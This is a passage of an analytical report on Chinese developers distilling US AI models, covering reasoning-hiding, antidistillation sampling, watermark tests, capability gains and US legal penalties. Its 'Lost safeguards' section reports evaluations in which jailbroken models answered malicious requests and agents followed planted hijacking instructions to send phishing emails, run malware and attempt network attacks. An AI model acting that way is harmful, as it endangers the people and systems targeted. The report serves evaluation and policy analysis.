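Both findings may be right. Javaheri and colleagues used only mathematics problems and students with at most 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi K3's size. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, whereas a long security task may give the student few chances to learn what a summary left out. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and more might have changed its results. For now, summaries seem likely to slow a distiller down and raise its costs, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's success in hiding reasoning does not show how much weaker the resulting Chinese models will be.

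Refusing to discuss a dangerous subject at all gives stronger protection. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering certain cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues credit these safeguards with defeating Z.AI's attempt to distill cybersecurity skills from the model. Security professionals are also refused those answers, so a company can reasonably block only a few subjects this way.

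### Antidistillation sampling

A company could instead show the full reasoning but word it so that a student model learns little from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this as the model writes. To choose each token, the method estimates how much training on each candidate would damage a small "proxy" model, which stands in for the unknown student.

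Let *ℓ* be the proxy's error on a task such as mathematics, and *θ* its parameters. One training step on token *x*, with step size *η*, changes that error by approximately

$$\Delta(x) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\; \nabla \log p_{\theta}(x) \big\rangle$$

A positive value means that learning the token makes the proxy worse. Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same product also measures how much each token's log probability changes when the proxy moves slightly in the direction *g* = ∇*ℓ*(*θ*), which the company needs to calculate only once. Dropping the constant *η* gives

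$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x) - \log p_{\theta}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

where *ε* is a very small number. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$q(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

The temperature is *τ*, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the teacher gives two suitable words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature is 1, and *λ*Δ̂ is 0 for the likelier word and 0.7 for the other. Their probabilities become about 0.43 and 0.57, so the teacher is now more likely to choose the word that is less useful for training a student model. A nonsensical word with an original probability of 0.001 would need a *λ*Δ̂ of about 6 to become comparably likely.

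Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and tested students from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could still answer 70% of questions correctly while training on its reasoning left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature to make the text more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that the method requires two extra runs of the proxy for every token, and that the teacher's answers get worse as the protection gets stronger. Accuracy doesn't capture the whole loss. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether the reasoning remains fluent and usable. Customers who read the steps to learn from them use the reasoning much as a student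 model does.

Newer methods are designed to reduce these drawbacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so the changes are harder to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten reasoning lowered student models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, to about 10%, close to random guessing. A variant that swapped only 30 tokens had little effect.

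Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions nearly matched a student trained on unaltered reasoning. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher itself performed very badly. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. The students had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones, but it is a serious problem for a defense meant to preserve the teacher's usefulness.

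In February, Anthropic was developing its own ways to make Claude's answers less useful for extraction, according to Just Security. The results Anthropic published in October measure how much data distillers collected, but not how well a student model learned from altered text.

### Watermarks and tests of a model's origin

A watermark can provide evidence of distillation afterward, though it does not prevent it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and other tokens at each position, and the model slightly favors the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more of them than chance would produce. The watermark also slightly restricts the wording honest users receive, which matters most where only one word or symbol is correct, as in code.

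The preference for green tokens can pass to a student model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that they could detect it when only 5% of the text used to fine-tune a student carried the watermark. The probability of a signal that strong arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

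*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to run such a test. The investigator feeds watermarked text into the suspected student, records its most likely token at each position, and counts how many are green. If half the vocabulary is green, a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text should produce about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,250 would be five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. The investigator must leave out repeated phrases, because any model may copy green tokens from its input.

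The test is easiest on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because anyone can see the model's predictions at every position. But the teacher's owner must have added the watermark before the distiller collected the answers. Without a watermark, Sander and colleagues found it difficult to show in realistic conditions that a model had trained on another's text. Javaheri and colleagues warn that methods based on subtle patterns in text tend to be fragile, so a negative result would not clear a developer.

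*How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes hidden signatures that a student model would pick up whether it learned from the original model's probabilities or only from its text. Even a clear match would not show how the student model's developer got the text.

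## How much Chinese models gain from distillation

Whether these defenses justify the burden on honest customers depends on how much a distiller gains from the answers it collects. Some American officials have made much stronger claims about that gain than others. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development and said it greatly shortened their timelines. Michael Kratsios was more guarded in April, writing in NSTM-4 that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times.

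Both statements could be true, since a student model may get much of its ability from its teacher and still be weaker than the teacher. Reuters' sources disagreed more directly. The American official who called distillation the main reason for China's progress was familiar with talks between US and Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne. The two people who called it one factor among several also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

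### Gains in controlled experiments

Early experiments suggested that a model trained on another model's output picked up its style but little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data hardly covered, the training closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT. Since then, developers have started from stronger base models, used much more data, and trained on step-by-step reasoning as well as final answers.

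DeepSeek tried the newer approach on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, using about 4 billion tokens of examples. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares these models with their teacher, R1. The tests are AIME and MATH, which are both sets of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
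|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student model scored below R1 on every test, which fits Kratsios's statement, but the gap varied widely between tests. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on the AIME. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

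DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone. That version scored 47% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. At that size, training on a strong model's outputs helped much more than reinforcement learning did.

In those tests, DeepSeek owned the teacher and had access to all of its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a test that used the American models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and the researchers tested it on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH.

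| Training data for the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Reasoning added about 50 points on the easy problems but no more than 5 on the hard ones, which were probably too difficult for such a small student model. The starting score on GSM8K is so low that some of the gain may come from learning to write out steps and give answers in a format the test accepts. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full reasoning.

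Access to a teacher model's reasoning also helps more with some skills than with others. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defenses, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach a 7-billion-parameter one. Removing the teacher's reasoning cut the effectiveness of distillation on a mathematics test to 46% of its normal level but made little difference on the two other tests, one of which covered coding. None of the other eight defenses lowered effectiveness by more than 7% on any test. Hidden reasoning may therefore hinder a distiller who wants ordinary coding help less than one who wants mathematical skill, although the result might differ for models from different families.

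### From small students to frontier models

None of these students had more than 32 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A large model that already solves most of its teacher's problems has less to learn from that teacher, so a Chinese flagship model would not necessarily gain as much as the small students did.

In a broader analysis, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could make a developer's computing several times as effective, though probably not ten times. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined. If distillation made each chip three times as effective, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's computing would perform like one with three-tenths.

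The evidence for that estimate is thin, as the essay admits. On GPQA, the Qwen students matched models pretrained with several times more compute, while on MATH they matched models pretrained with at least hundreds of times more, so the saving depends on the benchmark. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, which resembles the 2023 finding.

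Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimated the size of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, far more than a short chat would use. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was 20 billion tokens, so Lambert thought the two companies had enough to improve their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

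Anthropic's September figures made that last judgment outdated. On the same assumption, the 12.1 million exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek over two weeks in July would contain 120 to 300 billion tokens. Those exchanges came too late to help DeepSeek's V4, which was released in April.

The volume of answers a student model trains on is a crude measure of how much it gains. Lambert notes that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse. A student can also surpass its teacher. He attributes much of an earlier Claude Sonnet model's lead over the larger Opus to Anthropic distilling Opus well.

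### A start for reinforcement learning

The main technical argument against the "critical core" claim is that distillation mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which matters more. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model learns from its own attempts in that stage, so a developer can't replace them with Claude's. Access to Claude's reasoning also doesn't solve the hard parts, which are building varied exercises and preventing the model from earning points by cheating.

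DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a model could learn to reason this way without example solutions, by training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after general pretraining. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distills other models, concedes that the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. R1-Zero also had some exposure to American output. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's acknowledgment that the OpenAI-generated answers in its web data "may lead the base model to acquire knowledge from other powerful models indirectly".

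Distillation can be valuable even if it is only a start. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and its developer lets it try each problem 16 times. It will succeed at least once on only about 0.16% of the problems. On the rest, every attempt scores zero, and under DeepSeek's method the model learns nothing from a group of equal scores. If distilled examples raise the success rate to 1 in 20, the model will succeed at least once on about 56% of the problems, which gives it successes to learn from during reinforcement learning. A developer can reach the same rate without distillation by sampling many more attempts and training on the few good ones, but that uses computing power, which Chinese developers are short of.

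This fits Lambert's more recent account in *How distillation is used today*. He thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. After that, a developer still has to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation's share of the final performance to keep falling as developers put more into reinforcement learning. He, too, doubts the charge that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Given the timing, he thinks Fable "likely had no impact", though he has no access to Moonshot's records.

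The Chinese documents reviewed by Reuters show how widely developers use distillation, but not how much it improves their best models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were well behind the frontier by then, and the models trained on their output were not flagship models.

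If American companies stopped distillation completely, the effect would probably vary by developer. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, from Interconnected (not Lambert's newsletter), predicts a temporary setback that hurts independent developers most. Large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's video. Developers could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies already do through data suppliers. Beren thinks Chinese developers distill because it is much cheaper than organizing people, so losing it might raise their expenses more than it weakens their models.

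### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure in the dispute comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
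| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total is a reasonable estimate of the cost of running the final training once, but a very poor guide to the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also omits salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. Commentators, including Just Security, often give it as the cost of R1, but R1 required further training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

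The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure "misleading" for another reason: it omits the "true cost" of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Adding the purchase price of that data would probably raise the figure only slightly. If DeepSeek had bought all 4.3 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning data from an American company, it would have paid about $64,000 at $15 per million tokens, or $257,000 at $60 per million. That is 1% to 5% of the published total, not counting any answers it discarded.

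The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without using an American model. That could be far more, but they gave no estimate. The omitted research costs are probably larger than the omitted data costs. According to Epoch AI, most of an AI developer's computing budget goes to experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

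### The gap between American and Chinese models

Some estimates put Chinese models almost level with American ones. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at around 3%.

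A small gap in test scores can hide a large difference in ability, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported that it scored 90% on GPQA, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (CAISI, 2026). But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

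CAISI combines such results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

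CAISI expresses the gap as a length of time by comparing a Chinese model with the progress of American models. The organizations in the table measured different things, so their figures do not form a trend.

| Estimate | Comparison | Chinese or open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models, using 16 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), July | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which had similar ability | About 6 months between releases |
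| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese with American models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight with closed models from any country | 4 months on average |

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the method. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, which it had committed to before seeing the results, put V4 eight months behind. The difference fits Kratsios's claim, quoted by ASIS International, that distilled models appear comparable "on select benchmarks". But any developer has reason to publish its best scores, whether or not it uses distillation.

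Even when a Chinese model's lag is measured precisely, its length in months depends on whether an analyst matches the model with the next stronger American one, the next weaker one or a smooth trend line, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. According to IAPS, the British government estimates that frontier capabilities now double every four months, down from eight, and that leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind. A model that far behind would have a quarter of the leader's capability at the new pace, compared with half at the old one.

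### Other explanations for China's progress

Chinese developers have made technical advances of their own. DeepSeek invented a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to a group of answers, and a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs. But Epoch AI doubts that developers with little computing power innovate faster overall, because testing ideas takes computing power and many of the most important ideas came from OpenAI and Google.

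Published research also helps developers catch up, as does copying rivals' ideas rather than their models' outputs. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less computing power. Once rivals know that something works, they know where to put their effort. American companies also build on Chinese work. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the Cursor coding tool, acknowledged building a recent product on a Moonshot model.

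Talent is harder to compare. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay. But Lambert thinks access to talent is very similar in both countries. Neither suggests that better staff alone would let Chinese companies overcome their shortage of chips.

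China's shortage of AI computing is severe but uneven. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. American officials also believe that DeepSeek trained its latest model, V4, on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If they are right, some of V4's performance came from American hardware, and crediting all of it to distillation would overstate distillation's effect.

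A shrinking gap between American and Chinese models cannot by itself show how much distillation contributed. If distillation saves a Chinese developer three months and a lack of chips delays it by three, the gap doesn't change, although both effects are large. If the developer then gets more chips, the gap narrows without any increase in distillation. A slowdown in the United States would narrow it too. The effects of chips and distillation also depend on each other, because a developer with more chips can do more reinforcement learning to build on what it gained from distillation.

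It isn't clear that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk much. Epoch AI's essay finds it fairly stable and tentatively attributes this to a similarly stable gap in computing power. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between the models may be widening.

A rough comparison of developers counts against the idea that the heaviest distiller gains the most. By February, Anthropic had attributed more than 80 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May. However, DeepSeek may have distilled other models or escaped detection. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same large model, one with output from American models and one without, and give both the same reinforcement learning. The accused developers could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the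 result.

### Lost safeguards

A distilled model may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Kratsios described their removal as deliberate, but Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training, which could happen unintentionally.

Distillation can leave out a model's safeguards by accident. A developer that collects programming answers and keeps only those that pass its tests may have thousands of helpful answers in its data but few refusals, so the student model has few examples from which to learn to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards, such as a separate classifier that screens customers' requests, aren't part of the teacher model's answers, so the student's developer must decide whether to build its own.

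In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528. With a common jailbreak, the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, these agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

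Z.AI's GLM-5.2, tested in July 2026, did considerably better. It refused most malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a public jailbreak, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, where the request was not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.AI of distillation, so the contrast suggests that a developer accused of distillation can still add safeguards. The comparison is rough because the tests were not identical.

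Censorship is further evidence of developers' choices. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. That pattern probably comes from Moonshot's own training or the Chinese text it used, not from Claude or ChatGPT, and the same would apply to some of the model's other behavior.

CAISI's comparisons also include differences unrelated to distillation. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, it ran the American models with the protections customers get, including any separate classifiers, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded parameters on its own servers. Some of the American advantage may therefore come from filters outside the models. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on a teacher model's answers and another on similar answers written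 by people, then compare how often each copy refuses dangerous requests before and after training.

How much an open-weight model gained from distillation may matter less than what it can do. Anyone who downloads the parameters can remove its refusals, whether the model learned them from Claude or from its own developer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of exploit development, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

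## Law, penalties and China's response

No American statute specifically prohibits distillation. A company that sues a distiller, or a prosecutor who charges one, must rely on laws written for other conduct, and how well those laws apply depends mostly on how the distiller obtained the model's answers. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) thinks the existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws are probably too weak to deal with large, coordinated campaigns. The government can impose its own penalties under a much lower legal threshold, but it has been slow to do so.

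### Contracts and computer access

The simplest claim is breach of contract, which requires a company to show that the distiller accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. Someone who signs up for Claude under their own name and trains a competing model on the answers has almost certainly broken Anthropic's terms. But the developers in this dispute allegedly used false names or resellers, and a developer that bought a reseller's saved transcripts may never have accepted any terms.

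Loss is also hard to prove, because distillers often pay for the answers they use. Anthropic could claim the sales it lost to a rival model, but it would have to prove how much of that model's success came from Claude, and nobody has managed to measure that from outside the rival company.

A distiller might also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that copied public posts, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system for material it didn't own. Even if Anthropic won, it would struggle to collect damages from a company whose staff and assets are in China. In practice, the terms are most useful as grounds for closing accounts, which Anthropic can do without going to court.

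The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under the act if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 in a year, including expenses such as the investigation. Misusing information obtained through authorized access does not normally violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police sergeant who had taken money to look up a license plate, because he was authorized to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter under the act. By the same logic, a customer with a valid account does not violate the act by training a model on the answers.

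The Act fits better when a company has already told the developer to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm broke the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook had ordered it to stop and blocked its network addresses, even though individual Facebook users had given the firm permission. A developer that opens new accounts under false names after Anthropic bans it is in a similar position, even if a reseller is willing to give it access. Just Security considers unauthorized access a more direct fit than trade-secret theft because the developer uses false credentials.

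Using stolen payment cards or passwords is also a crime under other fraud laws. Those charges would be easier to prove, but they might apply only to the reseller. Just Security notes that an indictment under any of these laws would be hard to enforce against anyone in China.

### Trade secrets and copyright

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Federal law prohibits acquiring one by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A distiller never gets the model's parameters, which plainly qualify as trade secrets. The model's ordinary answers hardly qualify, because the company sells them to anyone it accepts as a customer.

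Hidden chains of thought are the best candidate for trade secret protection. OpenAI and Anthropic go to considerable trouble to conceal them, and Chinese developers allegedly used deception to extract them. A developer could reply that studying a product's output to work out how it operates is reverse engineering, but that reply is weaker if the developer lied to get access.

The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute about life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote on Compulife's public website, but the defendants used a program to copy millions of them. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind the website. Anthropic could make the same argument about millions of individually unremarkable answers from Claude. The comparison is imperfect because the copied quotes reproduced part of Compulife's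 database, whereas Claude's answers do not reproduce the model's parameters.

Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs are trade secrets, so it would not rely first on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides sanctions for significant trade-secret theft. IAPS wants Congress to deem companies that the government identifies as distillers to have engaged in activity connected to such theft. That would make it easier to impose the sanctions, but a court could still reach a different conclusion in a private lawsuit.

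Copyright is the least promising theory. A copyright owner must show that someone copied protected expression. American law also requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so an answer that a model writes by itself has no copyright. OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights the company has in an answer. Copyright also does not protect methods, and a distiller often wants the student model to learn a method of solving problems.

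OpenAI might have a much better case if people, rather than its models, had written the answers. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a competing legal search tool on summaries by Thomson Reuters' editors. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's defense of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ross appealed.

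### American companies' own training data

One objection to the US complaints is that American AI companies also trained on other people's work without permission. Just Security acknowledges that they copied material from the internet, often in ways that may have broken websites' terms, and that copyright owners are suing them over it. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with Anthropic, responded to Anthropic's February accusations by calling it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The charge has some basis. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

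One of Just Security's three replies is that the distillers deliberately evaded access restrictions with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. That evasion distinguishes them from a company that copies an open website, but less clearly from one that downloads books it knows to be pirated.

The stronger reply is that the remedies differ. American courts can hold American companies liable for copyright infringement, and authors who sued Anthropic obtained a large settlement. Anthropic has little prospect of getting anything comparable from MiniMax or Moonshot.

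Just Security mainly argues that the government has its own security interest, whatever the companies have done. It cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts are good evidence that China's military uses DeepSeek, though they don't establish that DeepSeek's useful capabilities came from Claude or ChatGPT. The security interest can justify government action, but it doesn't justify describing all training on another company's output as theft, since American developers defend their own training on unlicensed text as lawful. Johnson calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

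### Penalties available now

The government does not have to resolve these legal questions to add a company to the Entity List. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote. Just Security argues that the public evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this test. That is probably right, because the test requires so little.

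Once a company is listed, suppliers need a license to send it American chips, software or other controlled products, and officials can review applications with a presumption of denial. A listing would add less for the most advanced chips because the United States already restricts their sale to China. But in January 2026 the administration agreed to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips case by case, and a listing with a presumption of denial would override that policy for the listed company.

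The Commerce Department already imposed this penalty on Zhipu (Z.AI), listing it in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military through AI development, not for distillation. Zhipu has continued to release competitive models, and Anthropic says Zhipu distilled Claude in the summer of 2026. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it evidently did not stop the company from getting Claude's answers or training on them. The case is a poor test of deterrence, however, because Zhipu had no reason to think that ending distillation would get it off the list.

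Blocking sanctions are much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, freeze a company's American assets and prohibit Americans from doing business with it. An existing sanctions program against cyberattacks might cover distillation, but Just Security recommends a separate one with milder measures that the government could use first.

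The table shows the main options.

| Measure | Effect on a distiller | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need licenses, which officials normally refuse | Does not stop it from renting chips abroad or creating new subsidiaries |
| Ban on cloud services under IEEPA | American cloud companies may not rent it computing for training | Foreign cloud companies can replace them |
| Sanctions on individuals and resellers | Americans may not deal with the people or firms that ran a campaign | New people and firms can take over |
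| Investment restrictions | Americans may not invest in its securities | Has little effect on a company with other sources of money |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Loses access to some defense business and may suffer reputational damage | Most distillers sell little or nothing to the Pentagon |
| Full blocking sanctions | Loses access to its American assets and business partners | Greatest risk of retaliation and harm to American users |

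Just Security proposes imposing the penalties in phases. Commerce would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with a narrow exception for discussions of AI safety. If the companies continued, the president would ban American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction the executives, engineers and resellers responsible for the distillation campaigns. The last phase would be full blocking sanctions on the companies, and possibly penalties for foreign cloud providers that kept helping them.

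The heaviest sanctions come last because a company that can still avoid them has more reason to cooperate. For the same reason, each step would come with conditions for lifting it, such as verifiable commitments to end distillation and dismantle the fraudulent accounts. Verification would be difficult, because if Anthropic saw no more traffic from Moonshot, Moonshot might have stopped or might have found better resellers.

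By early December 2026, the government had not announced sanctions against any of the six companies for distillation or added any of them to the Entity List for it. In June it was holding off on listing DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, and in mid-November Hansen was still urging it to list the Chinese companies involved. Michael Kratsios had promised in April to explore ways to hold distillers accountable, which had led to public accusations but no known penalties.

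### The House bill

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the government to investigate distillation, publish the names of foreign distillers and consider penalties. Two Michigan Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the bill on April 15, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The original text put the State Department in charge of the investigation, but the committee gave that job to the Commerce Department.

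The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to train or improve another model. The extraction must involve getting around access controls, using false or unauthorized credentials, or breaking terms that prohibit such training. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume and coordination of the requests, their concentration on particular skills, or a match between their timing and another model's development.

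This definition settles some questions that Trump left open in NSPM-11. Moonshot would be free to train on GPT-oss-20b, because OpenAI published that model's parameters. The penalties would apply to a French start-up that carried out an extraction attack on Claude but not to an American one, because the bill covers only foreign companies and individuals, whatever their country. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers could also count as attackers if they broke OpenAI's terms. A developer that only buys transcripts is harder to classify, because the definition refers to "querying" a model, which the buyer has not done.

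Maldonado objects to relying on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She wants the definition to require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. This seems a clear improvement because it would exclude small academic projects while still covering campaigns that use thousands of false accounts. A developer that distilled Claude openly under its own name would escape federal sanctions, but Anthropic could close its account.

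The timetable would be fairly slow, as the example dates show.

| Time after enactment | What the government must do | Date if enacted on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
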